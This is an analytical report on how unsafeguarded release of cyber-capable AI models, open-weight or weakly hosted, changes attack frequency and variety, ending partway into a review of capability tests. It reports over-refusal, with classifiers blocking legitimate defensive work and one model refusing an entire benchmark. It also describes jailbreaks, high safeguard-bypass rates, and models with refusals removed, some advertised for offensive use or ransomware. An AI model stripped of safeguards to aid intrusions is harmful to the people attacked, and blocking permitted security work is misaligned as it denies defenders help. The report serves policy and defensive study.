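# How releasing cyber-capable AI models without misuse safeguards affects the frequency and variety of attacks

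## Open-weight release, misuse safeguards and the terms for measuring attacks

A cyber-capable AI model is a language model or similar system that can find flaws in software and build working attacks on them with little human help. Security teams use such models to find flaws before criminals do, but criminals can also use them to break in. Developers therefore usually add misuse safeguards, which are measures meant to stop a model from helping with harmful acts. They may train the model to refuse certain requests, filter what users type and what the model answers, watch accounts for abuse, or admit only vetted customers. How many of these safeguards stay in force depends largely on how the developer releases the model.

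### Open-weight and hosted models

Training an AI model produces its weights, the billions of numbers that encode what it can do. If the developer keeps the weights private and lets people use the model only through a service, it is a hosted model, which many writers call "closed". An open-weight model is one whose weights the developer has published, so anyone can download, run and modify it. Publication benefits users, who can keep their data on their own machines, adapt the model to a task, and rely on a version that no provider will change.

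Open-weight release also takes away most of the developer's control. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) lists five properties that set open-weight models apart: broader access, easier customisation, the ability to run them locally, the developer's inability to withdraw them, and its inability to monitor or moderate their use. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) compares two OpenAI releases that show the difference in withdrawal most clearly. In April 2025 OpenAI updated its hosted model GPT-4o, outside evaluators found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI went back to the old version. It could not do this with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that people download more than three million times a month. A developer can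 ask a download site to remove a file, but the copies already on other people's disks keep working, and their owners can pass them on. Some developers don't use a central site at all. NTIA, a telecommunications agency in the US Commerce Department, noted that the French company Mistral AI released its Mixtral 8x7B model through BitTorrent, a file-sharing protocol that no single party controls.

A model that is free to download can still be hard to run. The Chinese company Z.ai published GLM-5.3 in August 2026. Cornelißen (2026), in *GLM-5.3*, says the model needs at least 217 gigabytes to run and calls the hardware hurdle brutal. An attacker who lacks the hardware can rent it.

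### Three ways for a model to reach attackers without working safeguards

Publishing a model's weights is one way it can end up without misuse safeguards, because users can switch off any filter that sits outside the model and can often retrain it to drop its refusals. The next section covers which safeguards hold. Commercial hosting companies may still provide some oversight, since they know which models their customers use, but nobody monitors models run on private hardware.

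A hosted service with weak safeguards can give an attacker much the same help on a given day as an open-weight model. But every request to a hosted service passes through the operator's servers, so the operator can keep records and limit future misuse by banning an account, tightening a filter overnight or shutting the model down.

A leak or theft gives other people the weights against the developer's will. RAND (2024), a US policy research organisation, reports that this had already happened to at least one leading model, Meta's LLaMA in March 2023, and arguably to a second, a Mistral model in January 2024, with no way of getting the weights back. To use stolen weights without restriction, a person needs little more than the model's architecture, which the weights may themselves reveal, and computing power, which RAND then estimated to cost under half a cent per thousand tokens (a token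 is a fragment of a word). Much depends on how many people get a copy. A leak onto the open internet works like an open-weight release, except that the developer had no chance to prepare the model for it, while a theft by one intelligence service may give the model only to that service.

"Unsafeguarded release" means making a model available with no misuse safeguards, or with safeguards that users can easily bypass or remove. The term includes poorly protected hosted services and, in practice, many open-weight releases. Theft of a model does not count as release, though it gives the thief the same unsafeguarded access.

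### The parts of an attack

A vulnerability is a software flaw that someone could use to cause harm. An exploit is code or input that uses the flaw to make a system do something its owner does not allow. A zero-day is a vulnerability that neither the vendor nor the wider security community has yet found or dealt with, so called because the vendor has had zero days to respond.

Once the vendor publishes a fix, or patch, the flaw is no longer a zero-day, but attackers can learn from the patch where to look and exploit the flaw on machines that haven't been updated. The time between a patch's publication and its installation on users' machines is called the patch gap. Goldstein's *Six Reasons Claude Mythos Is an Inflection Point for AI* quotes the AI researcher Dan Hendrycks as saying that power plants and water systems often go years without updates, because changing one component can break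 others.

An exploit is usually one step in a longer attack, and some attacks need none. Suppose a criminal group targets a manufacturer with ransomware, software that locks a victim's files so that the attacker can demand payment. The group might get in with an employee's stolen password or through a server that still lacks a months-old patch. Once inside, it runs its own software, gains wider permissions and moves from machine to machine until it reaches the file servers and the backups. It then copies out confidential data, encrypts the originals and leaves a ransom demand. Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) note in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* that real campaigns typically combine several techniques, in sequence or in parallel.

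Analysts often describe the stages of an attack with MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue that sorts attackers' behaviour into tactics such as initial access, execution and impact. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) uses it to split an attack into steps and gives each step its own probability of success. If a hypothetical attack needs five steps, and each works 80% of the time independently of the others, the whole attack works about 33% of the time (0.8⁵). Making one step certain raises the figure to 41%, while raising every step to 90% gives 59%. Modest help with every step can therefore be more useful to an attacker than a lot of help with one.

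### From amateurs to states: OC1 to OC5

Attackers' resources vary widely, and a model that greatly helps one attacker may be useless to another. RAND devised a scale of five "operational capacities", OC1 to OC5, which other researchers, including Murray and colleagues, have since adopted. Each level includes the abilities of those below it.

| Level | Roughly comparable to | Budget for the operation | Typical operations |
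|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | One person with limited professional expertise, working for several days | Up to $1,000 | Hobbyist hacking; wholly untargeted attacks by more experienced hackers |
| OC2 | One broadly capable person, working for several weeks | Up to $10,000 | Individual professional hackers; lower-priority attacks by capable groups |
| OC3 | Ten experienced professionals, working for several months | Up to $1 million | Well-known criminal groups, industrial espionage, insiders |
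| OC4 | 100 people from several professions, working for a year with state resources | Up to $10 million | Leading state-sponsored groups, many intelligence agencies |
| OC5 | 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of the public state of the art, working for years | Up to $1 billion | The few top-priority operations of the most capable states |

The OC levels grade operations, so even a skilled gang is running an OC1 operation when it sends the same crude attack across the whole internet. The scale is a rough guide because it combines money, skill, staff and prior access into one number, and RAND describes the levels as thresholds along a continuum. OC3 is especially mixed, since it includes both disgruntled employees and criminal syndicates.

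RAND says each of the top cyber nations can run more than 100 OC4 operations a year, and it puts the number of OC5 operations at a handful. Any large increase in the number of attacks would therefore almost certainly have to come from the lower levels of the scale, even if the most damaging single attack came from the top.

### Counting attacks

Attack frequency here means the number of attacks that people attempt in a given period, whether or not those attacks succeed or are detected. Murray and colleagues estimate risk from four quantities: the number of attackers, the attempts each makes per year, the chance that an attempt succeeds, and the damage from each success. Multiplying the first two gives attack frequency, and multiplying that by the chance of success gives the expected number of successful attacks.

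Suppose 1,000 attackers each make ten attempts a year and 2% of attempts succeed, giving 10,000 attempts and 200 successes. If a model doubles their attempts but makes their work sloppier, so that only 1% succeed, attack frequency doubles but the number of successful attacks stays at 200. A model could also double the successes without changing the number of attempts. Uplift is the gain in what an attacker can do with a model compared with a stated alternative, the baseline. Murray and colleagues distinguish volume uplift, an increase in how many attacks people can launch, from efficacy uplift, an increase in the chance of success, and target uplift, the ability to go after larger or better-defended victims. Here, volume uplift is the ratio of attempts with the model to attempts in the baseline.

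Most records count detected attacks, so they can show a false increase or miss real attacks. If 200 attacks succeed each year and defenders detect half of them one year and 60% the next, the recorded total rises from 100 to 120 even though the number of successful attacks hasn't changed. Missed attacks are more likely when the attackers are sophisticated. RAND points out that most long-running intrusions by advanced groups last years before anyone discovers them, and that estimates based only on detected operations will systematically understate how common advanced techniques are. Open-weight models add another difficulty because there is no central log of who used them or for what.

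Attack variety is the range of techniques, exploited flaws, targets and aims found among attacks, together with how evenly attacks are spread across them. For example, two years might each have 1,000 attacks using the same five techniques. If one technique accounts for 960 attacks in the first year and the other four for ten each, a defender could stop nearly all of that year's attacks with one good countermeasure. That would not be true of the second year if each technique accounts for 200 attacks. Ecologists measure the same thing in animal populations by squaring each type's share, adding the squares and dividing one by the sum. The result is an "effective number" of types, which is about 1.1 for the first year and 5 for the second. Attacks can become more frequent and less varied at the same time, as when a million copies of one fraudulent email are sent.

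### Two baselines for marginal risk

Marginal risk is the risk a release adds beyond what attackers could already do with other tools and models. Kapoor and colleagues define it as the increase in risk from intentional misuse relative to closed models or pre-existing technologies such as web search. *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024), the proceedings of a meeting at Columbia University, records the same two comparisons from an earlier policy brief. The definition allows either comparison, and the two can give very different answers.

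Suppose, again with invented numbers, that attackers would make 1,000 attempts a year with no AI, 1,500 with access only to hosted models whose safeguards block some requests, and 1,800 after a model is released without safeguards. Volume uplift is then 1.8 compared with no AI and 1.2 compared with safeguarded AI. Only the second figure measures the effect of the missing safeguards. Murray and colleagues set their baseline at negligible or no use of AI, so their estimates concern how much AI helps attackers overall. Reading them as the effect of publishing a model's weights would overstate that effect wherever safeguarded models already help attackers.

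A government planning its cyber defences needs to know the total change in attacks, whatever caused it. A developer deciding whether to publish weights needs the comparison with safeguarded AI, and must also count the open-weight models that people have already downloaded. Counting those models can greatly reduce the estimated effect of a release. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that when the Beijing company Moonshot AI was preparing to publish the model in autumn 2026, a rival open-weight model from DeepSeek scored higher on Moonshot's own exploit test. A release can therefore give attackers large uplift over having no AI but add little to what they could already download. A series of such releases may still be harmful, since each one becomes part of the baseline for the next.

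### The releases of 2026

On 7 April 2026 the US company Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview but withheld it from general release. It gave access to Project Glasswing, a group of several dozen organisations including Amazon, Apple, Google and Microsoft, so that they could find and repair flaws first. According to Goldstein, no developer had previously restricted a model because of its destructive potential in cybersecurity. Anthropic had found thousands of zero-days in its tests, and 99% of them still had no defence when it announced the model.

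Z.ai's open-weight GLM-5.2 followed in June. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) ranked it the most cyber-capable open-weight model at the time of testing, four to seven months behind comparable closed models. This delay, called the capability gap, is the time it takes for an open-weight model to match a closed model's cyber ability. AISI treats it as time for defenders to prepare.

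Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 on 16 July, according to the Beijing Municipal Government's *Beijing-Based Enterprise Releases World's Largest Open-Source LLM* (2026), and published the weights later. Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, gave 27 July as the date for the weights on its countdown page, *Upcoming release* (2026). The Decoder's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 open weights and infrastructure* confirmed that they were published.

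Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August but held back the weights for two weeks of further testing and hardening because the model had become so good at finding and exploiting flaws. Meanwhile, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking*, Z.ai ran a tiered programme that admitted only selected security partners. The company conceded that it could not control how people modified or used the model after publication. Cornelißen reported that Z.ai posted the weights on 28 August.

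Moonshot AI released Kimi K3.1 Pro on 23 October through its own apps and programming interface, and promised the full weights by 4 November (*Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog*). TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) confirmed on 5 November that they were out. Moonshot said it had removed material related to cyberattacks from the training data. Casper and colleagues recommend staged release because it lets a developer watch for unexpected uses and change its plans before releasing the weights. For Kimi K3, GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3.1 Pro, the period before the weights came out lasted about two weeks at most.

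## Safeguards against cyber misuse and which of them survive release

Refusal training changes a model's weights, so it is included when the developer releases them, but anyone who has the weights can change them again. Most other misuse safeguards are outside the model and are not included in the download. The developer runs filters and keeps account records on its own servers, and it checks customers before giving them access. Someone running the model on private hardware would have to add these safeguards voluntarily, and an attacker has no reason to.

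The table compares the five main safeguards. Its entries on attackers are inferences from how each safeguard works, because tests usually measure how often a safeguard fails and rarely measure which attackers it would have stopped.

| Safeguard | What it acts on | Attackers it mainly affects | Cost to legitimate defenders | Once people have the weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal training | The model's own readiness to help | Casual users who ask openly for harmful help | Refusals of work that only looks harmful | Still there at first, but users can remove it |
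| Classifiers | Each request and answer passing through the service | Amateurs and many professionals; slows skilled groups | Blocked security work, especially under a cautious setting | Gone, unless whoever runs the model adds one |
| Account monitoring and bans | Patterns across an account's requests | Repeat offenders and large campaigns | Less privacy for confidential code and incident data | Gone on private hardware; commercial hosts may do some |
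| Vetted access | Who may use the model | Nearly everyone outside the approved group, except thieves and insiders | Paperwork, delay, and exclusion of those who don't qualify | Gone for good |
| Staged release | When each group gets the model | Everyone outside the first group, for a limited time | Later access for defenders outside the first group | Over, though flaws fixed in the meantime stay fixed |

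### Refusal training

Developers train a model to decline harmful requests using examples of the responses they want. This is harder in cybersecurity than in most fields because harmful and legitimate requests can be identically worded. A penetration tester, whom a company pays to break into its own systems, needs the same exploit as a criminal. Unless the user mentions a criminal purpose, a model that relies only on the wording will help both or neither.

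The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a government testing body, tested the safeguards of Z.ai's open-weight model GLM-5.2 for its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026). Testers first gave the model 30 requests that each stated a malicious or unauthorised purpose. It refused most of them, even when the testers added a publicly known jailbreak, which is a prompt designed to get past a model's safeguards. The jailbreaks often made its answers less detailed. The testers then gave it ten agentic exploit-development tasks, in which it could use software tools over up to 300 turns. These tasks did not state a criminal purpose, and GLM-5.2 never refused. Its training therefore mostly stops people who say they mean harm.

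The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive-cyber tasks set by SaferAI, a safety nonprofit, while Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 refused so consistently that SaferAI could not finish the benchmark on it. The GLM-5.2 result is starker than CAISI's, but the two are compatible if SaferAI's tasks resembled CAISI's second set more than its first. A model that refuses security tasks as consistently as Claude did will probably refuse some legitimate security work too.

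Other government tests of open-weight models also found that safeguards blocked little. AISI wrote that safeguards left its evaluations of recent open-weight models "largely unimpeded". DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused, mainly on tasks in reverse engineering (working out how a program functions from its finished form), but the testers easily got past those refusals. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint British and American study, found that the safeguards on Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 did not stop the model from attempting exploit development or offensive operations. The two institutes first published the assessment on 23 July, four days before the weights were due to be released, so nobody had needed to modify the model to get this result.

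The highest published failure rates are for GLM-5.3. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) bypassed its safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time in simulated tests, using techniques they call simple. The same attacks failed against safeguarded Claude models, but this doesn't show how Claude would hold up against a skilled and patient attacker. The researchers chose the attacks, and they work for Anthropic, which competes with GLM-5.3's developer, Z.ai, and gains commercially if customers and governments come to distrust open-weight models. The finding that GLM-5.3's safeguards are weak is still credible, because two government institutes with no competing products found weak safeguards in its predecessor and in Kimi K3. The exact percentages deserve less weight until researchers with no commercial interest in the result repeat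 the test.

All of these figures understate the problem for open-weight models. CAISI tested GLM-5.2 with its refusal training intact and describes its results as a lower bound, since people with the weights can remove the refusals. Even a 100% refusal rate on CAISI's test would do little to stop an attacker who modifies the model or downloads a copy that someone else has modified.

### Classifiers on requests and answers

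A classifier is a separate AI system that scans user inputs and model outputs and blocks any it classifies as dangerous. Because it runs alongside the model, a developer can retrain it or make it stricter without changing the model.

Anthropic has published an unusually detailed account of the classifiers on Claude Fable 5, the version of its strongest 2026 model that anyone could sign up for. They sort security-related requests into four categories:

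- Prohibited uses give attackers much more than they give defenders. Examples are ransomware, sabotage of power or water systems, and smuggling out stolen data. The classifiers are meant to block all of these.
- High-risk dual uses are dangerous but also part of security professionals' daily work, such as penetration testing and exploit development. Anthropic expects to block them until it has better ways to limit access to people it knows to be acting legitimately.
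- Low-risk dual uses lean towards defence, such as scanning public systems or finding flaws that other tools can already find. Many get through, but the classifiers still block a large fraction.
- Benign uses include fixing known flaws, installing patches, analysing logs and studying captured malware. Any block here is probably a mistake.

The blocks in the last two categories come from what Anthropic calls a safety margin, which means the classifier allows only requests that look very clearly safe. Anthropic made this margin wider for Fable 5 than for earlier models. A wider margin catches more attacks, but it can also block a lot of legitimate work, because most people who ask about security are not criminals.

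Suppose a service receives 100,000 security-related requests a day, of which 1,000 are malicious. A classifier that catches 95% of the malicious requests and wrongly blocks 5% of the rest stops 950 malicious requests and 4,950 legitimate ones. If it is set to block more readily, it might catch 99% and wrongly block 15%, stopping 990 malicious requests and 14,850 legitimate ones. In this invented example, the stricter setting blocks about 250 more legitimate requests for each additional malicious request it stops.

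When Hugging Face, the model-sharing site, was investigating a break-in that involved OpenAI's models, guardrails on leading US models blocked its requests for help, and according to Axios the company used GLM-5.2 instead. Anthropic now lists incident response as benign, but logs and code from a real attack contain a lot of attack material, so a cautious filter can easily mistake the work for misuse.

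Anthropic aims to stop Fable 5 from finding vulnerabilities that other widely available models cannot find. If many such models can find a vulnerability, Anthropic considers it beneficial for Fable 5 to find it too, so that someone can fix it. A capable open-weight release from another company can therefore loosen the safeguards on a hosted model like Fable 5, because some kinds of vulnerability research move from the high-risk category to the low-risk one. Anthropic blocks the automatic generation of exploits in either case.

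Classifiers don't survive the release of a model's weights, because anyone who runs the model themselves can leave the classifier out. A company that hosts an open-weight model for paying customers can still install one. Mistral has published a small open-weight classifier called Shieldstral, which screens text and images against rules written in plain language. It helps organizations such as hospitals and software firms that want to offer an open-weight model responsibly.

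### Account monitoring and bans

Refusal training and classifiers mostly apply to the current exchange. Monitoring covers a whole account, where a series of individually harmless requests may add up to an intrusion. Anthropic describes part of its monitoring as "offline", meaning that the review happens after the exchange. Offline review can miss an attack that is over in an hour, but it works better against campaigns that last for weeks, and it leaves records that investigators can use.

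Bans also make the other safeguards more effective by limiting how many times an attacker can try. For example, a filter might let through one harmful request in ten, with each request independent of the others. If the operator closes an account after three harmful requests, the account holder has a 27% chance of getting at least one answer. With the same filter and no ban, the chance passes 90% after 22 requests. An attacker with many stolen or fake accounts can offset a ban, but each account takes time or money to get, and opening many is itself suspicious.

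Some defenders prefer to run open-weight models themselves, partly because a bank or a government agency may be unwilling to send its source code, or evidence from a live break-in, to an outside company that keeps records. Attackers who run the models themselves get the same privacy. AISI points out that monitoring, classifiers and bans all depend on controlling access to the model, and that nobody can apply them universally once the weights are public.

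### Vetted access: Fable 5, Mythos 5 and OpenAI's programme

With vetted access, a provider decides what to allow based on who the user is rather than what they request. If it knows that a user works for a power company's security team, it can allow exploit development that it would block for a stranger.

Anthropic offers one model in two versions. The journalists Baptista and Chen describe Mythos as a version of Fable 5 with the cybersecurity safeguards removed, which only vetted organisations can use. Everyone else gets Fable 5 with its classifiers. According to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, both Anthropic and OpenAI require organisations to register before they can use the models most capable of exploiting flaws. Registration has allowed OpenAI to relax other safeguards. Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) reported in June that the company had just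 made GPT-5.5-Cyber, its security model, more permissive and more capable.

Restricting access to approved users is probably the strongest of the five safeguards against ordinary criminals, who would have to pose as a legitimate organisation, take over an approved account or recruit an insider. A state intelligence service could attempt any of these, or try to steal the weights. The burden on defenders depends on how many users are approved and who they are. A small software project or a hospital abroad may need the help as much as a large bank and have far less chance of being approved.

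Access to a hosted model can end quickly, as it did in June 2026. The US government restricted Fable 5 and Mythos 5 to citizens, and Anthropic suspended Fable 5, according to *Top Agentic Performance, Low Cost*. The dispute was about a jailbreak. SecureWorld's *Alert* reports that Anthropic complied within hours but publicly disagreed with the government about how severe the jailbreak was, while White House adviser David Sacks blamed the company for declining to fix it on the government's terms. About two weeks later, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick allowed Anthropic to restore Mythos 5 to roughly 100 vetted US organisations, including federal agencies and operators of critical infrastructure. Fable 5 stayed offline longer but has since returned worldwide.

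The episode shows that a hosted model can be shut down within hours, and that a shutdown cuts off defenders as well as attackers. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 a day after the US restriction. No government or company could have shut that model down in the same way, no matter how serious a jailbreak someone found.

### Staged release and Z.ai's two weeks

Staged release gives some people access to a model earlier than others. Z.ai did this with GLM-5.3 in August, when it held back the weights for two weeks. KrASIA's *Z.ai says GLM-5.3 nears Anthropic in cyber defense as coding gains accelerate* reports that the company at first limited the most sensitive security functions to selected partners and verified users, under a programme it called "trusted access". During those two weeks, Z.ai's arrangement resembled Anthropic's and OpenAI's. The company then published the weights under the MIT licence,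 which lets people use and modify them for almost any purpose, so users no longer needed to be vetted.

Delaying a release can reduce risk by giving the developer time to strengthen the model's safeguards and by letting defenders use the model to find and fix flaws before attackers have it. Z.ai said it would use its delay to strengthen its safety controls, but a month after it released the weights, Fasano and colleagues reported bypass rates of 64% or more. The extra work may have helped compared with an earlier version, but it did not make the safeguards hard to bypass.

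On the second, two weeks is short. Security researchers usually give a software vendor 90 days to fix a flaw before publishing it, and users then need time to install the fix. A partner who found a serious flaw on the first day of the delay could easily still have been waiting for the patch when Z.ai released the weights.

Anthropic's restriction of Mythos Preview lasted much longer. Anthropic announced the model 143 days before Z.ai posted GLM-5.3, whose release Fasano and colleagues treat as the arrival of similar capabilities without meaningful safeguards. They say Project Glasswing's members found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in that time. A staged release delays only one company's model, so it protects people only until another developer publishes something comparable.

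### Jailbreaks in closed models

Safeguards on closed models fail too. According to The Next Web, the safety nonprofit Far.ai tested two of them, Gemini 3.1 Pro from Google and Grok 4.5 from xAI, and discovered universal jailbreaks by the hundred. A universal jailbreak is a single technique that works on many different harmful requests.

Anthropic has drafted a severity scale for jailbreaks, because the number of jailbreaks is a poor measure of the harm they could do. The scale scores each jailbreak on how far it takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many different tasks it works on, how little effort it takes to use, and how easily someone could get hold of it. The total determines a level from 0 to 4, and each level is meant to be several times worse than the one below. Reviewers may then raise the level but not lower it. A jailbreak that gives the attacker nothing new is rated 0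 and not scored further.

Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used logging software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that led a model to discover Log4Shell before anyone knew of it would have scored high. The same jailbreak producing the same output today would score 0, because the score reflects marginal risk and every scanner already detects the flaw.

Safeguard failures can last longer in models with released weights than in hosted models. The developer of a hosted model can respond to a jailbreak once someone reports it, and Anthropic runs a programme for outside researchers to report jailbreaks they find in Fable 5. Z.ai can also respond to jailbreaks reported in its own hosted service, and can fix the next version of its weights, but it cannot fix the copies of GLM-5.3 that people already have.

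This advantage depends on the operator learning of the jailbreak and acting on it. An attacker who keeps a technique secret may use it for months. The June dispute also showed that a company and a government can disagree about whether a jailbreak needs urgent action.

### Safeguards designed for open weights

Since users can remove refusals, some researchers have tried to keep dangerous knowledge out of models by filtering the training data. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues tested this in *Deep Ignorance* (2025) by training models from scratch without texts related to biological weapons. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens of further training on the missing subject, more than ten times as much as earlier methods could withstand. They showed no noticeable loss of general ability, but they could still use dangerous information supplied in the prompt.

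The method probably works less well for cybersecurity than for biological weapons. Texts on biological weapons are fairly separate from other writing, while writing an exploit takes mostly ordinary programming knowledge. A developer that removed everything useful for finding flaws would also remove much of what makes a model good at fixing them.

Filtering the text a model is first trained on also does not stop it from learning security skills later through practice. According to Z.ai's Hugging Face page for GLM-5.3, the model has the same base model as GLM-5.2, and all of its gains came from post-training, the stage after that initial training. Axios reports that Z.ai had the model practise security tasks in controlled environments. Someone with enough computing power could give a filtered model the same practice.

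Moonshot AI removed cyberattack material from Kimi K3.1 Pro's training data, the most prominent recent use of filtering in this field. If this did reduce the model's skill, the reduction should last even after someone removes the model's refusals, because removing refusals does not restore the skill. Anyone who wants the skill back would have to train it in, which takes more expertise and money than downloading a copy with the refusals removed. Filtering would therefore stop amateurs for longer than it would stop well-funded groups.

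Tamper-resistant training is meant to make later attempts to restore a model's harmful abilities fail or become expensive. *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Tamirisa et al., 2024) reported safeguards, including some covering cybersecurity knowledge, that withstood hundreds of steps of retraining meant to undo them. *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Qi et al., 2024) found that small changes to the test could make the same defences fail, and warned that evaluations can easily make a safeguard look more durable than it is. Both studies used models much weaker than those of 2026, and the government tests of GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 found nothing that resembled a durable safeguard.

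### Modified models on Hugging Face

Attackers don't need to know how to remove a model's safeguards if someone else has posted a version without them. *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (Stokel-Walker, 2026), a November article on the news site Transformer, reported that the platform had hosted more than 6,500 models in July with tags indicating that their makers had removed the safeguards. Many were still there when the article appeared. The tags cover models for any purpose, so the figure doesn't measure the number of capable hacking tools, and one modified copy of a strong model could matter more than thousands of weak ones.

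Some of the models are clearly relevant to cyber misuse, though. In early October, Hugging Face took down a version of GLM-5.3 that its maker had advertised for offensive cyber use. The same person still had an "unrestricted" version of Kimi K3.1 on the site, as well as another modified GLM-5.3 that users could access only after accepting conditions. A separate group offered a GLM-5.3 derivative that it said was built for offensive security, and claimed to have tested it on producing working ransomware.

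Anthropic's tests support the general point of the makers' claims, although those claims are advertising. Stokel-Walker says that GLM-5.3 complied with every harmful request in one set of tests after the researchers removed its restrictions. The maker of the modified version still on the site puts its refusal rate at 7.5%. By either figure, the refusal training has almost no remaining effect.

Hugging Face's content policy forbids models designed to disrupt systems, gain unauthorised access or generate malicious code. A model without refusals is not necessarily designed for any of those things. The company did not answer when Transformer asked why it had removed one model explicitly branded for attacks and left others. Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, who develops a tool for removing refusals, argues that the process just "turns a model into an answering machine". Andrew Arditi, whose 2024 research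 provided the scientific basis for such tools, told Transformer that he felt torn.

Alan Woodward, a security expert at the University of Surrey, accepts that determined criminals could remove the safeguards themselves, but considers it a different matter to offer the modified models to everyone. This seems right. Platform rules can't keep a modified GLM-5.3 from a competent criminal group, which can make its own or get one by file-sharing, but they can make it harder to find for the many people who would otherwise come across it through a search. The effect would be larger if the platform applied its policy consistently.

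### What EU and US law requires

The EU's AI Act does not ban publishing a model's weights, but it imposes duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", including those who release the weights. They must test the model, including by deliberately attacking it, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. These duties have applied since August 2025, and the accompanying voluntary code of practice lists cyber offence among the risks that signatories must assess. The Act does not specify which safeguards developers must use, so it is hard to determine what counts as adequate mitigation when users can remove most safeguards.

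A model falls under these duties automatically if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. A common rule of thumb estimates training compute as six operations per active parameter per token of text. A model with 40 billion active parameters trained on 30 trillion tokens would therefore need about 7 × 10²⁴ operations, which is below the threshold. Models below the threshold are covered only if the European Commission decides to designate them. Its 2025 guidelines suggest treating someone who modifies a model as a new provider only if the modification took more than a third of the original training compute. Removing refusals takes far less than that, so people who post models with the refusals removed will generally escape the developer's duties.

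The main federal scheme in the US is voluntary. The Next Web describes it as a White House framework for reviewing certain closed frontier models for cyber risk, and it reportedly did not cover open-weight models at the time of the article. In August, the administration appeared to be considering ways to regulate open-weight models, according to Axios. The government had already restricted two hosted models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, in June, although one of them had some of the strictest cyber safeguards on the market.

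California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act took effect in January 2026. As passed, it requires companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue whose models took more than 10²⁶ operations to train to publish a safety framework and explain how they follow it. Z.ai published no safety framework for GLM-5.2. Based on CAISI's figure of $105 million for Z.ai's 2025 revenue, the law did not require one.

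Chinese law also matters because the developers of GLM, Kimi and DeepSeek are Chinese. The Next Web cites Graham Webster of Stanford as saying that China's rules target political content and social stability more than catastrophic misuse in cybersecurity or biology.

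## What tests show released models can do

Removing a model's safeguards gives an attacker only the abilities the model already has. Researchers measure these abilities with tasks ranging from short puzzles to attacks on browsers that hundreds of millions of people use, and a high score means something different for each kind of task.

### Kinds of test and what each leaves out

| Kind of test | What the model has to do | What the test leaves out |
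|---|---|---|
| Narrow tasks | Solve a short, self-contained problem, such as breaking a weak cipher | Choosing a target and linking many steps together |
| Exploit-building benchmarks | Turn a known flaw into a working exploit | Discovering the flaw, delivering the exploit, and whatever the attacker does next |
| Cyber ranges | Carry out a multi-step attack on a simulated network | Usually defenders, alarms and the disorder of real networks |
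| Trials on real software | Attack a current product in an isolated copy | Real victims and their other defences |

Many narrow tasks are "capture the flag" problems, in which the solver breaks into a small practice system to retrieve a hidden piece of text. Testers can run hundreds of them and mark them automatically, but a model's rank depends on which test they choose. In CAISI's tests, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored higher than Anthropic's Mythos Preview on capture-the-flag problems (70.5% against 65.6%) but much lower on building exploits (40.7% against 57.2%). Results also depend on the harness, the software that gives the model its task, runs its commands and returns the output. eWeek's *Z.ai's GLM-5.2 Tests the Limits of Open-Weight Cybersecurity AI* describes a test by the software company Graphistry in which GLM-5.2 solved 28 of 59 problems, as many as some setups that used closed models.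 Claude Opus solved 35 in Graphistry's own harness.

CyberGym, a benchmark that developers often cite, tests whether a model can find flaws that people have already documented. Making a program crash is only the first step in finding a flaw. In the CyberGym paper, which Cornelißen cites, people checked 759 crashes by hand and confirmed nine zero-days.

ExploitBench, which researchers at Carnegie Mellon University developed, tests models on 41 flaws, all from after 2023, in V8, the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs the code in web pages. The model receives a vulnerable copy of V8 and the patch, and has to build the most powerful exploit it can. It earns "flags" for 16 abilities, from crashing the faulty code to running any code the attacker chooses. In CAISI's version, the score is the share of available flags the model captures. Because the model has the patch from the start, ExploitBench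 doesn't test whether it can find flaws, but the model is in much the same position as an attacker working in the patch gap.

Cyber ranges test whether a model can combine such skills. Liu, Dai and colleagues (2026) say in *AGENTCYBERRANGE* that public benchmarks mostly capture isolated skills and that few researchers have access to an open, reproducible range with several machines. Much of the evidence from ranges therefore comes from a few institutes and companies, and outsiders can't easily repeat their tests.

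Trials on real software come closest to an actual attack, but they usually stop once the exploit works. Anthropic's *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits*, which studies exploits for flaws that already have a public patch, lists other steps a real campaign needs, including finding targets, getting the exploit to them and avoiding detection. Anthropic argues that building the exploit used to be the biggest bottleneck because few people have the reverse-engineering skill, so a test of that step alone can still matter a great deal.

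### AISI's July study of the capability gap

In July 2026 AISI published its first public measurement of how far open-weight models trail closed ones in cyber ability. It tested GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, which it picked as candidates for the strongest open-weight model at release.

The larger part of the study used 70 narrow tasks in areas such as vulnerability research, reverse engineering, web attacks and cryptography. AISI graded the tasks by the experience a person would typically need to complete them. Eighteen suit a technical person who is new to security, 25 suit an apprentice with one to three years in the field, 19 suit a practitioner with three to ten years, and eight suit an expert with more than ten years. Each model had five attempts at every task, with up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt.

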